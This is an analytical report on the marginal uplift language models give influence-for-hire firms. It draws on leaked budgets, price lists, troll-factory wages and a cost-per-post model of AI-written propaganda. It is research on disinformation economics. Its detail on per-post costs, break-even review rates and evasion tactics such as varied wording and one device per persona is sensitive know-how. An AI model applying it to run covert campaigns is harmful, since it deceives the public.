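# How much language models add to influence operations that can already be bought

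## What do influence-for-hire firms sell, and what counts as uplift from AI?

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what an audience believes or does. Its message can be true, but the sponsor usually hides who is speaking or how few people hold the view. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which this definition follows, adds that some operations try to persuade people or rouse those who already agree, while others only try to draw attention away from an awkward story by filling the conversation with other topics.

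Governments run influence operations themselves, but anyone with enough money can hire an influence-for-hire firm, a private business that plans or runs them for clients. Lindsay Hundley of Meta, which owns Facebook, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Meta had identified dozens of these firms since 2017 (testimony on openparliament.ca). CIMA's *Disinformation for Hire* counts more than 65 such firms in 48 countries since 2018, with governments, politicians and parties as frequent customers.

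Influence campaigns were already for sale before language models (AI systems that write text on request) were good enough to help produce them. In 2019 the security company Recorded Future hired two Russian-speaking sellers, one to praise a company and the other to attack it. The sellers did not know that the company was fictitious, as Axios' *Disinformation as a service crosses borders with ease* (2019) reported. Both men answered questions patiently and showed samples of earlier work, and the whole process took less than a month, according to Recorded Future's *The Price of Influence*. Because clients could already buy a campaign made without a language model, we need to estimate how much cheaper or better a model makes it.

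### Three kinds of seller

Engagement sellers, the retail end of the business, sell likes, views, comments, shares or followers in fixed quantities. Their products are easy to understand and simply priced, according to NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies this market. Customers use much the same tools whether they want to get more likes on their photos, cheat advertisers or sway an election. The sellers are easy to find, and researchers at the centre came across their paid advertisements on Google and Bing. However, many of the advertised services are fraudulent, and some sellers extort their own customers.

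Suppliers of accounts and phone numbers are further up the supply chain. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) starts from the observation that any online operation has to get online. It needs an IP address, probably an email address or a mobile number, and hosting if it runs a website. On social media it also needs fake accounts, meaning accounts whose stated owner does not exist or does not control them. Many platforms send a one-time code to a phone number before they open an account (SMS verification), which creates demand for phone numbers in bulk.

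Full-service firms take a client's aim and run the campaign. Many look like ordinary marketing agencies because they also do ordinary marketing. ISD's *Commercial disinformation* describes a company that ran a covert campaign aimed at the UK, Europe and the US while it also advertised K-pop acts. The difference between the two lines of work is covertness, and The Strategist's *Influence for hire* likewise distinguishes disclosed political campaigning from the hidden kind. Part of the attraction for a state is that the firm carries the risk of exposure, which a language model cannot do.

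The categories overlap, since a full-service firm can buy accounts and likes from the other sellers. *Disinformation-as-a-Service* (Gouliev, 2026) surveyed more than 25 marketplaces on the open web and 15 on the dark web, and found that influence was sold as separate modules.

### One campaign from brief to report

A hypothetical port operator wants a city council to approve a new terminal, but local opinion is unfavorable. It asks a firm to make it look for six weeks as though residents are keen on the jobs the terminal would bring.

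The firm begins by planning. It has to learn which councillors are wavering, what residents resent about the port and where they talk to each other. A model can summarize the local press quickly, but some of this information comes only from the client or from people in the city.

Then someone has to write the content, for example 600 short posts and eight articles for a made-up local news site. This takes skilled labor because the writer must sound like a resident. Goldstein and colleagues note that investigators often catch fake accounts through misused idioms or repeated text. A language model replaces a person more directly at this stage than at any other.

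The firm needs accounts to publish the posts. If it uses 60, each needs an email address or phone number, a plausible picture and some history. A worker has to keep them all running and replace the ones the platform removes.

Distribution is a separate problem, because sixty accounts with no followers can talk to each other for six weeks without any resident noticing. To gain reach (the number of real people who see the material), the firm needs access to an existing audience. It might pay for advertisements, recruit a local influencer, join a neighbourhood group or interest a journalist. It might also buy engagement, in the hope that the platform's ranking system will count it as real popularity.

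The last step is reporting to the client, who cannot see whether any minds have changed and so receives counts of views and likes. This step requires data and the client's trust. A firm that has bought engagement can present it as success. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an election-manipulation platform that an Istanbul company sold for use in Malaysia, and mentions a dashboard showing views and likes in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify.

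Nimmo and Hutchins divide operations more finely, into ten phases. As listed in SecurityWeek, these run from acquiring and disguising assets, through testing platform defenses and evading detection, to "enabling longevity". None of the ten is named for writing. That is partly because the model also covers hacking and scams, but the list still suggests how much of the work is not writing.

### The baseline, and three buyers

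Marginal uplift is the improvement in cost, scale or effect that a language model brings over the baseline, and the baseline is the best result that the same client could have bought or produced without one. For a fixed budget,

$$U = R_{\text{AI}} - \max(R_{\text{made}}, R_{\text{bought}})$$

where $R_{\text{AI}}$ is the best result with a model, $R_{\text{made}}$ is what the client could do alone without one, and $R_{\text{bought}}$ is what the client could have hired.

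The idea comes from work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk such models add beyond that from closed models and older technology. They want analysts to identify the actor, the actor's resources, and the existing risks and defenses before claiming that a model increases risk. Six of the seven misuse studies they checked left out part of this analysis.

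The $R_{\text{bought}}$ term is easy to forget. Anthropic, discussing cyber operations, defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. It also reports that its language model, Claude, raised one Russian state media staffer's output well beyond what that person could have produced unaided. That is no doubt true, but a state broadcaster can hire a second staffer, so the uplift to the broadcaster is smaller than the uplift to the employee.

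Three invented buyers show how much this matters. The figures are also invented, and count posts published in a month on a fixed budget.

| Buyer | Made by hand | Bought from a firm | Best result with a model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with a large budget | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Mid-sized political campaign | 300 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 600 |
| Person with a few hundred dollars | 100 | cannot afford one | 1,200 | 1,100 |

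The state already has more writers than its accounts can use. If it could publish only 40,000 posts before the platforms noticed, a model would add no posts, though it may save wages. A model may also help the state write for foreigners whose slang its staff do not know, but the state can already buy that help. Axios described contractors in Russia and the Philippines with the language skills and cultural background to join English-language conversations overseas.

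The political campaign's volunteers can write 300 posts, and a firm it could hire would deliver 3,000. If the firm uses a language model, it can deliver 3,600 for the same fee, so the model's uplift is 600 posts. Comparing the firm's new output with the volunteers' would put the uplift at 3,300, but the campaign could already have bought 2,700 of those posts without the model.

For someone with a few hundred dollars, the existing market offsets very little of what a language model adds, because they could never afford a full-service firm. They could afford a packet of likes, but that doesn't supply any text. Goldstein and colleagues give two real cases of this type. A researcher adapted a freely available model and put more than 30,000 generated posts on the message board 4chan, and a medical student submitted machine-written comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid program,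 which volunteers could not tell from human ones. Neither had to build an audience, because 4chan lets people post anonymously and officials are required to read consultation comments as part of their job. On a platform where reach depends on followers, 1,100 extra posts may find no readers.

The table therefore measures only one kind of gain. A saving in cost means running the same campaign for less money. A gain in scale means more posts, languages or accounts for the same money. A gain in effect means that more people change what they believe or do, which neither of the other two guarantees. For example, Anthropic's report describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement.

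### The Breakout Scale

Outsiders can rarely measure an influence operation's effect, so investigators usually measure how far it spreads. They commonly use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo set out in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020).

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
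| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it outside social media |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

The scale is appealing because analysts can apply it immediately, using public evidence, without measuring whether the people targeted changed their behavior, according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*. Anthropic put the French agency's network in Category Two and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four. The Russian operation's material aired daily on an FM radio station that already had listeners before Claude wrote anything for it.

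The scale's lower categories count communities and platforms, not how many people looked. Anthropic rated a fake-news operation in Bangladesh as Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience beyond the channels and accounts where they appeared. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality, but fits badly when a fake persona works by befriending a few people or settling into a community. Language models make long conversations cheap, so this gap matters more now than it did in 2020.

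### What people expected, and why they disagree

Goldstein and colleagues published the fullest early forecast in January 2023. It grew out of an October 2021 workshop of 30 specialists in AI, influence operations and policy. Models at the time lost coherence over long passages and could produce only about 1,500 words at once. Goldstein and colleagues identified three limits on existing operations (resources, message quality and ease of detection) and considered whether models would loosen them.

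It sorted the likely changes under actors, behavior and content. Cheaper text would attract more propagandists, including new kinds, and hired firms that automated their writing would gain an advantage over those that did not. Campaigns would grow, expensive tactics such as testing a message on one platform before using it on another would become cheaper, and new tactics would appear, such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time. The writing would become more convincing, particularly from propagandists who knew the target's language or culture poorly, and harder to spot, because a model can word the same point differently every time.

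The forecast expressed high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations but called their exact application unclear. A companion summary, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns* by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, made the stronger prediction that models would "likely transform" online operations. The two predictions about actors are also in some tension, because a newcomer who can run a campaign alone with a model has less reason to hire a firm.

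The forecast rests on the assumption that producing text was limiting operations. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of this argument in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They argue that human staff are expensive, post at a limited pace and are slow to learn from what works, while a "swarm" of AI agents could maintain thousands of personas with their own memories, vary what each one says, adjust to reactions in real time and run without breaks. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, raises the same concern but predicts that gaps in language and training data will limit fully autonomous operations.

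Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take the opposite view, that text was never scarce. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, they argue that getting falsehoods into people's feeds costs far more than making them, and that generative AI does not reduce that larger cost. Their example is an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market. The image was crude, and a digital artist could have made a better one in ten minutes. The hoax spread because the account behind it had a blue check and verified accounts with large followings repeated it. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they write that bad actors get "a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

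Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that producing more misinformation changes what people consume only if it was in short supply or some demand for it was unmet. They see no sign of either, since misinformation is already abundant and free and the average internet user consumes very little of it. They concede that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies, which is a weakness here because many clients of influence-for-hire firms work elsewhere.

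Both sides cite Russia's social media operation around the 2016 US election. Studies found no detectable effect on attitudes or voting, and one percent of Twitter users saw 70% of the operation's content. Schroeder and colleagues think this shows the limits of human-run operations, and that AI can help overcome them. Kapoor and Narayanan think it suggests that people exaggerate what such operations can do, however much text they produce. The episode alone can't show which interpretation is right, because nobody ran the same operation from the same accounts with better writing.

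Anthropic's 2026 cases somewhat support the second reading, because most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement and the widest reach came through state media that already had an audience. But Anthropic often interrupts operations while their owners are still building them, so its sample would look weak under either reading. The 2023 argument was about tools that make text and images. Agents that also run the accounts and test the messages would cut costs at other stages of the port operator's campaign, if the platforms didn't notice them.

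## What do leaked files, price lists and contracts show about prices and labor?

A language model can save an influence-for-hire firm only money that the firm was already spending. Firms do not publish their finances, so outsiders learn about that spending from job advertisements, leaked files, procurement notices, sales pitches and a well-documented undercover purchase. Some of these sources show what a client paid, while others show what the work cost the firm. The client's price can be far higher because it also has to cover accounts, managers, failed attempts and profit.

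### What the writers earned

The best-known employer of paid posters is the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg "troll factory" behind Russia's operation around the 2016 US election. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, collected press reports of its wages. BuzzFeed News found job advertisements from 2014 and 2015 in which the agency offered "social media specialists" and "content managers" 40,000 rubles a month, which Musser converted to between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. The range is wide because the ruble lost much of its value in late 2014 and because Musser had to guess whether staff worked 160 or 240 hours a month.

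In 2014 BuzzFeed reported that the agency had 600 staff and a budget of $10 million, half of it for cash payments. If all of that cash went to wages, a rough estimate of average pay is $3.62 to $5.44 an hour in 2022 dollars. Musser points out that writers may have earned less, because the average includes people in other jobs.

Pay was lower still at Cyber Front Z, a Russian operation that seems to have some link to the Internet Research Agency. A reporter from the St. Petersburg publication *Fontanka* interviewed for a job there in 2022 and received an offer worth $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Employees had to write 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. The Internet Research Agency's Twitter staff had to post only five or six times an hour.

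Dividing pay by quota gives a labor cost per post of 6 to 14 cents at Cyber Front Z and 46 cents to $1.91 at the Internet Research Agency. Musser pools these figures into an average of 44 cents and uses it as the starting point for estimating how much a model could save. But the average combines two kinds of work, and the gap in cost comes more from the quotas than from the wages. A worker at Cyber Front Z had at most three minutes for each comment under somebody else's post, while someone running a Twitter persona has to find a subject, stay in character and answer people. Both quotas also include reused text, which staff often pasted many times, so a post written from scratch would have cost more than the average.

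Musser finds some support for the 44 cents in the nickname of China's paid commenters, the "50 Cent Party", taking it to mean about 50 US cents a post. The nickname refers to half a yuan, or about seven US cents in 2022, so the rumored Chinese rate is close to the pay at Cyber Front Z and far below Musser's average. The rumored rate is also poor evidence, because *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026), a study of China's public-opinion industry, found that pay varies widely and that much of the organized commenting comes from government employees and volunteers. The Communist Youth League alone organizes 20 million part-time volunteers. An authority that can call on them pays almost nothing for another comment in Chinese, with or without a model.

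In some countries, online posters are paid by the day or by the campaign. Kenyan influencers told Odanga Madung and Brian Obilo, who investigated the trade for the Mozilla Foundation in 2021, that they made about $10 to $15 for joining three campaigns in a day. Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard of Oxford University reported in 2017 that Rodrigo Duterte's presidential campaign in the Philippines had spent about $200,000 on 400 to 500 online posters, or $400 to $500 each if the posters received all of it. Neither report gives the number of posts required, so we can't calculate a cost per post. An influencer's fee also pays for the use of an account that people already follow, so it is a poor guide to the price of text.

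### What clients paid

In 2019, Recorded Future paid $1,850 to a seller it called Raskolnikov to praise its fictitious company, and $4,200 to another it called Doctor Zhivago to attack the company. Because these are payments for delivered work, they are better evidence than any advertised price.

Raskolnikov opened accounts for the company on several platforms and gathered more than 100 followers for each. He also wrote two nearly identical articles and placed them within two weeks, one in a minor outlet and the other in a newspaper that had been publishing for almost a century. His English was weak, so Recorded Future sent the articles back several times before they could pass as the work of a native speaker.

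The seller Doctor Zhivago wrote better English and claimed to have a team of journalists, editors, translators, search specialists and hackers. The seller placed articles on several sites and had older accounts post links to them. Newer accounts then reposted the links and befriended people in the country where the company supposedly operated. The seller usually opened a few thousand accounts for such a job because the platforms would ban many of them.

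The sellers' price lists give a separate price for each task. Doctor Zhivago asked $15 for an article of up to 1,000 characters, $8 for a social media post, $10 for translation from Russian into English and $1,500 for 10 to 15 days of search promotion. Raskolnikov asked $45 for an article and $100 for ten comments. Placing an article cost far more than writing one. Doctor Zhivago asked $100 to $650 for placement on obscure sites, $1,340 for middling ones and about $4,000 to more than $18,000 for well-known titles. At those prices, a short article written in Russian, translated into English and placed on a middling site would cost $1,365, with writing and translation making up less than 2% of the total.

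Asking prices don't show what a placement costs the seller, however, and some may be made up. Raskolnikov listed the *Financial Times* at $49,440, and nobody tested whether he could deliver. Six sites appear on both lists, and for each one Doctor Zhivago asked 2.2 to 2.6 times as much as Raskolnikov. If both sellers could place articles on those sites, placement cost less than half of Doctor Zhivago's price.

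The same gap appears in the price of a post. Doctor Zhivago charged $8, or about $9 in 2022 money, which is nearly five times the top of the range for the Internet Research Agency's labor cost per post and more than 60 times Cyber Front Z's. The comparison is loose, since Doctor Zhivago's posts could be longer, had to be in passable English and came from accounts the seller had to supply. Still, a firm that replaces its writer with a model saves the wage, which may be cents per post, and may keep charging the client $9.

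Recorded Future also shopped in an expensive market, the underground Russian-language forums where both sellers advertised. Researchers at NATO StratCom COE, who expected the dark web to have the most advanced tools for manipulating social media, found much higher prices there than on the open internet. A buyer who used an ordinary search engine might have paid less for the same likes and accounts, though this is weak evidence about the price of placing an article.

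In August 2026, a research bulletin of CEPOL, the EU's police training agency, published Gouliev's survey of the marketplaces. Gouliev sorts what they sell into engagement, amplification of a chosen message, and targeting, and also found that the suppliers overlap with ordinary cybercrime. The Russian campaign Doppelgänger, for example, used cloned news sites, software that tracks advertising traffic, and "bulletproof" hosting from companies that ignore complaints. Buying services separately makes each price easier to see but the total harder to work out, because no single seller has the whole bill.

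Most known figures for the top of the market come from sales pitches. Team Jorge is a group of Israeli contractors whose services included disinformation campaigns, account hacking and blackmail, according to ISD. Detector Media's *How private firms sell disinformation to authoritarian regimes* reports that the group's AIMS software can manage thousands of fake accounts. In February 2023, *The Guardian* reported that the group's leader, Tal Hanan, had told undercover reporters he charged €6 million to €15 million to interfere in an election.

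Leaked emails show that Hanan asked people in the trade for much less. In 2015 he wanted $160,000 from Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, for an eight-week campaign in Latin America. In 2017 he offered it his services in Kenya for $400,000 to $600,000 a month, and it turned him down because its clients would not pay that much. *The Guardian* found no evidence that either campaign went ahead. The refusal may be the best evidence of prices here, because the consultancy knew what its clients could afford, while Hanan gave the higher figure to strangers he was trying to impress.

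### Monitoring, managing and reporting

Leaked files from Russia's Social Design Agency show more fully how a large firm divides its labor. An FBI agent states in the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) that the firm has worked under the direction and control of the Russian Presidential Administration since at least 2022. The firm and other Russian companies ran Doppelgänger, which imitated real news sites to weaken support for Ukraine and influence foreign elections.

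Journalists obtained thousands of the agency's files in 2024. According to *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024), the staff included "ideologists", a "bot farm operator" and eight "commentators". Euromaidan Press reported that a monitoring team of 24, three times the number of commentators, followed more than 1,000 opinion leaders in six languages every day. The figure of 24 seems to come from a video the agency made to attract clients, so the team may have been smaller.

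The Social Design Agency still employs many people, although Detector Media argues that work which once took hundreds of employees in St. Petersburg now needs only a laptop. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026), which draws on a second leak, reports that Britain imposed sanctions in May 2026 on 49 people who worked at the agency, including writers, translators and video makers. Some of the agency's work has nothing to do with text. The second leak includes an internal report on an operation in which six people traveled to Paris in September 2025 and left pigs' heads outside mosques.

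For Germany and France, the agency's monthly quota for ordinary content was only 180 memes, 60 cartoons and 400 comments on articles. One person at Cyber Front Z would have finished 400 comments in two shifts. Even at the Internet Research Agency's highest labor cost per post, those comments would have cost less than $800. Other quotas were higher. A project aimed at Ukrainians required 300 comments a day, and one plan called for 50,000 comments a month across 20 regions of Ukraine.

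According to the affidavit, AI tools helped make some of Doppelgänger's advertisements, so the agency can't be treated as a firm that worked without AI. Laine and Morozova also quote instructions such as writing a 400-character comment in the voice of a 38-year-old American woman who wants to cut military aid. The journalists describe these as orders to commentators, but they would work just as well as prompts for a language model. The files are therefore better evidence of which jobs exist in such a firm than of what writing cost before language models.

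Chinese procurement records also include many notices for products and services that help officials watch and control public opinion. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* summarizes an analysis of about 3,100 of these notices from January 2007 to late August 2020. The notices use the word *yuqing*, which ChinaFile's *Message Control*, quoting the scholar Perry Link, defines as roughly what the people say about matters relevant to those who rule them. Officials have a personal reason to buy these services, because the Party treats an outburst of public anger as a failure of government, and such an outburst can damage their careers.

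Demand grew after a central directive in 2016 made government bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to such incidents. Ohlberg lists universities, courts, hospitals and tax bureaus among the regular customers. No national supplier dominates, and agencies often hire local companies or branches, so a Chinese authority that wants monitoring can choose among many competing sellers. Some of these also sell systems for posting comments. Even small cities with little contact abroad increasingly want suppliers to cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts.

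These notices are a poor guide to the price of a campaign abroad. Lingua Sinica's *Tracking Global Narratives* describes a contract that Beijing's municipal propaganda office gave to a subsidiary of the *Global Times*, a Party-owned tabloid. The contract covers monitoring more than 100 foreign outlets in eight languages, but no posting. Military and intelligence units are the most likely buyers of covert campaigns overseas, and Ohlberg notes that they usually do not publish detailed procurement information.

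The commenting systems sold in China show that managing people is itself a cost. One, called "Army Dog", lets an administrator assign tasks, hand out talking points, time the comments and track what each person has done. The three main features of a rival product from Beijing Wisdom Star are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. A firm would not need these features if software did all the commenting, and Ohlberg concludes that most systems still depend on human operators.

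For work abroad, Chinese firms are short of skilled people who know foreign languages, which is a different problem from high wages. Half a yuan may buy a comment in Chinese, but it won't buy one in convincing Polish. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that monitors and manipulates social media, suggest other limits. The company was short of funds and had trouble creating fake accounts on Facebook. To avoid detection, it ran each persona from a single device with a stable internet address, so each additional persona added work.

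### Numbers made for the client

The Social Design Agency claimed that its "Russian Digital Army" generated 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. Eight commentators would each have had to post 35,000 a day to reach that total. At Cyber Front Z's quota, the agency would have needed 1,400 people on shift every day. Either software posted nearly all of the comments or somebody inflated the count, so multiplying the total by a wage would not give a usable estimate of the agency's labor bill. The agency also claimed 39,899 "content units" for the same period, about 330 a day, which is more plausible for a staff of dozens.

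The agency's claims of success are weaker still. One document set targets such as 20% in the polls for the far-right party Alternative for Germany, but poll numbers can change for many reasons unrelated to memes. After right-wing parties gained seats in the 2024 European elections, the agency credited its social media campaign with "a serious success". *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a Lund University study of more than 3,000 of the leaked documents, concludes that people had overestimated the campaign's impact. It also finds that the agency used Western countermeasures to strengthen its own position.

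The agency's analysts counted views of articles debunking its stories along with views of the stories themselves, according to *“Pashinyan’s illness,” “looming war with Russia,” and “gas chambers on Mount Ararat”*, The Insider's investigation of Russian campaigns before Armenia's 2026 election. The agency could therefore report higher figures when its stories were debunked. Staff also told the Kremlin of their "success" with a false story about the Armenian prime minister buying property in Marseille. The Insider traces that story to Storm-1516, a separate network whose operators nobody has identified for certain.

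The same investigation documents both a pitch and its result. The agency proposed a news site for Armenians in Russia with an audience of up to 2.5 million users a month, although its own memo put that community at 1 million to 1.5 million people. The monthly targets were 200 long articles, 200 news items, 500 illustrations and 10 videos. By May 2026 the site had 81 followers on the Russian network VK, most of them staff or their acquaintances, and six on Facebook. The agency also told the client that it had launched the outlet, although its associates had owned the site for several years.

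The client had some control over spending. In chats from the second leak, Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the Presidential Administration, appears to oversee funding and wait for a superior's approval. At least one Armenian proposal apparently got no money. But if officials judge projects by the reports they receive, a model that produces more posts helps the firm just by giving it larger numbers to report.

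### Where the money went

The known bills for distribution are much larger than those for text. Another set of leaked Russian documents, which the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners analyzed, covers "the Company", which ran influence projects on three continents. In 2024 its political and media work cost about $750,000 a month. It often spent more than $300,000 a month to get articles published. Some journalists and outlets received up to $600 for a piece in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya. A report from August 2024 gives a budget of $340,000 for placing articles, videos and posts in a single anti-Western project. These prices also make Doctor Zhivago's list more plausible, because they record what a buyer spent.

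Advertising is the other visible expense. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimated the Social Design Agency's advertising spending in the EU from 480 leaked screenshots of Facebook's advertising tool and more than 8,000 advertisements that researchers had already detected. After the EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023, Meta earned at least $338,000 from the agency's advertisements, which drew more than 123,000 clicks. That is roughly $2.75 a click, more than the Internet Research Agency paid in wages for a post, and a click does not show that anyone read the page or believed it.

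Facebook published a similar figure for Archimedes Group, an Israeli political marketing firm, when it removed the firm's accounts and pages in May 2019. Those accounts and pages had spent about $812,000 on Facebook advertising between December 2012 and April 2019, much of it aimed at African countries. Facebook knew this figure because it sold the ads, but it could not see what Archimedes charged its clients or paid its writers.

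The table converts these amounts to 2022 dollars using US consumer prices, except for the Archimedes total, which covers more than six years. A dash means the evidence described here includes no figure.

| Record and type of evidence | Client price | Staff pay | Output or quota | What absorbed the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency: job advertisements and press reports, 2014–15 | Own budget of about $12 million (2014) | $2.86–9.53 an hour | 5–6 tweets an hour | Half for cash payments, probably wages |
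| Cyber Front Z: job offer, 2022 | — | $1.41–2.78 an hour | 200 comments a shift | Commenting |
| Kenyan influencers: interviews, 2021 | — | $11–16 a day | Three campaigns a day | Posting and use of accounts |
| Duterte campaign: academic report on the 2016 election | About $244,000 | At most $490–610 each | — | 400–500 posters |
| Raskolnikov: undercover purchase, 2019 | $2,120 | — | Two articles and several accounts | Writing, accounts, placement |
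| Doctor Zhivago: undercover purchase, 2019 | $4,810 | — | Several articles and a network of accounts | Writing, accounts, placement |
| Doctor Zhivago: price list, 2019 (asking prices) | $9 a post, $17 an article, $1,530 a middling placement | — | — | Mostly placement |
| Team Jorge: leaked emails, 2015 and 2017 (asking prices) | $198,000 for eight weeks; $480,000–720,000 a month | — | — | — |
| Team Jorge: sales pitch to undercover reporters, 2022 | $6.3–15.8 million an election | — | — | — |
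| Archimedes Group: platform disclosure, 2012–19 | — | — | — | $812,000 on Facebook advertising |
| Social Design Agency: leaks and researchers' estimate, 2023–24 | — | — | 180 memes, 60 cartoons and 400 comments a month for Germany and France | At least $320,000 on Meta advertising |
| "The Company": leaked budget, 2024 | About $700,000 a month | — | — | Often more than $280,000 a month on publishing articles |

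Estimating how much a model could save requires knowing what fraction of a campaign's budget goes to writing, and very few of these records include that. The Team Jorge prices and the Duterte figure are lump sums. The Cyber Front Z offer gives the labor cost of a comment but nothing about the rest of the operation. The records for Archimedes and the Social Design Agency give advertising costs but no total, and the Chinese notices mostly concern a different service.

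Recorded Future's purchases come closest to an itemized campaign. Raskolnikov's two articles would have cost $90 on his own price list, or 5% of what he received. Writing's true share was higher, because he also sold social media accounts and their content as a package, for $150 or $200. For Doctor Zhivago, the share may have been less than 1%. Two short articles, two middling placements and one round of search promotion come to $4,210 on the price list, almost exactly what Recorded Future paid, and the articles account for $30 of that. This total is a reconstruction, not the invoice, and it leaves out the social media posts. Both percentages are shares of the client's bill, and writing could be a larger share of the seller's costs if most of the profit came from placement.

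If the Company paid for articles out of its $750,000 monthly budget, publication took more than 40% of that budget in many months, leaving less than 60% for writing, planning, staff and everything else. Some of the money paid to journalists may have bought their writing as well as the space, so here too the cost of text can't be fully separated from the cost of distribution.

The Internet Research Agency spent half of its budget on cash payments to its 600 employees. Unless the other half included wages or outside writers, writing cost at most 50% of the budget, minus whatever the agency paid its managers, designers and technicians. That could still be a far larger share than in Recorded Future's purchases, which makes sense for an organization that employed hundreds of people to post all day. A model should therefore save more for an operation like this than for a small seller who spends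 most of a client's money on getting two articles published.

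## How much money can a language model save an influence firm?

A firm that replaces its writers with a language model still has to pay somebody to instruct the model, read its posts and throw out the bad ones. In 2023 Musser calculated how much a firm would save on short social media posts after paying for this work. The calculation covers only writing, so we need a second step to find the saving on a whole campaign.

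### The cost of one post

When people write every post, each one costs *w*/*L*, where *w* is the hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts a worker produces in an hour. Musser's average of 44 cents a post comes from the Russian troll factories' pay and quotas, which imply a *w* between $1.41 and $9.53 and an *L* between 5 and 25.

The cheapest way to use a language model is to publish whatever it writes. Each post then costs only the inference cost, *IC*, the price of running the model once. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Musser assumed 40 tokens per post, which cost $0.0006 to $0.0024 at 2023 prices, and allowed up to $0.024 in case a firm had to run a model on its own computers. All are far below 44 cents. But Musser expected most firms to have a person check the posts, except in campaigns that only try to distract people, where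 a few strange posts do no harm.

Checking brings in two more quantities. The usable-output rate, *p*, is the fraction of the model's outputs that the firm can post after at most a light edit. The review speed-up, α, is how many times faster a worker can generate and review a post than write one. A worker who writes *L* posts an hour can get through α*L* outputs, so each output costs *w*/(α*L*) in wages plus *IC*. The firm needs 1/*p* outputs for every post it publishes, which gives a cost per post of

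$$C_{\text{AI}} = \frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right)$$

Suppose that α is 6, *IC* is one cent and *p* is 0.75. Reviewing an output costs 44/6, or 7.3 cents, in wages, and running the model adds one cent. A quarter of the outputs are useless, so each published post costs 8.3/0.75, or 11.1 cents, which is 75% less than 44 cents.

Most of the cost is wages, so for a rough test we can ignore *IC*. AI is then cheaper whenever α is greater than 1/*p*. A worker who reviews six times as fast as they write can discard four of every five outputs and still save the firm money.

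The value of α is the weakest part of the calculation. Musser had no measurements from influence work and instead used figures for programmers who use AI to complete their code. In a Google study, programmers accepted 25% of the AI's suggestions and became 6% more efficient, which implies an α of about 4.3. Figures from the coding platform GitHub imply 9 to 10.5, if programmers there accepted suggestions at a similar rate. Musser therefore let α vary from 2 to 10. A firm can't raise α and *p* independently, because a worker who edits carefully can use more of the outputs but handles fewer per hour.

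Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations of these values. On average, AI became cheaper than human writing once *p* passed 0.25, and 95% of these break-even points fell between 0.12 and 0.51. At a *p* of 0.75, AI cut the cost of writing by about two thirds and saved about $3 million over 10 million posts. The average saving is lower than the 75% in the worked case because slow reviewers add more to the cost than fast ones take away.

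The saving could range from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mostly because wages and quotas vary. This range covers only the inputs Musser chose, so a firm that pays more than the Russian troll factories did could save more than $9.4 million.

Ten million posts is also a large number for a state-linked campaign. Musser estimated the size of such campaigns from files that Twitter released between October 2018 and December 2021, and only those linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had passed 10 million tweets. Russia's had about 5 million. Some of the Saudi and Egyptian accounts were already automated and posted verses from the Quran, so a language model would have saved little on their writing. The port operator's imaginary campaign needed only 600 posts, and by the figures in the worked case a model would save about $200 on them. A writer who can pass for a local resident would cost more than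 a commenter in St. Petersburg, so the saving would be larger, but it would still be small compared with the cost of running 60 accounts for six weeks.

Setting up a model need not cost much either. Musser considered a firm that spends $600 to adapt a freely available model. If the firm saved 33 cents a post, as in the worked case, it would recover the money after about 1,800 posts. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost OpenAI, would make sense only for a propagandist planning about 410 million posts.

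### Current prices

Musser's figures are 2023 estimates, and the price of running a model has fallen sharply since. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens of output in 2023. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI charged $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its GPT-6 models. Musser counted only the tokens in the post, but a firm would also pay for the prompt, which might include a description of the persona and the comment to answer. With a 1,000-token prompt, a 40-token post from Luna costs about a hundredth of a cent.

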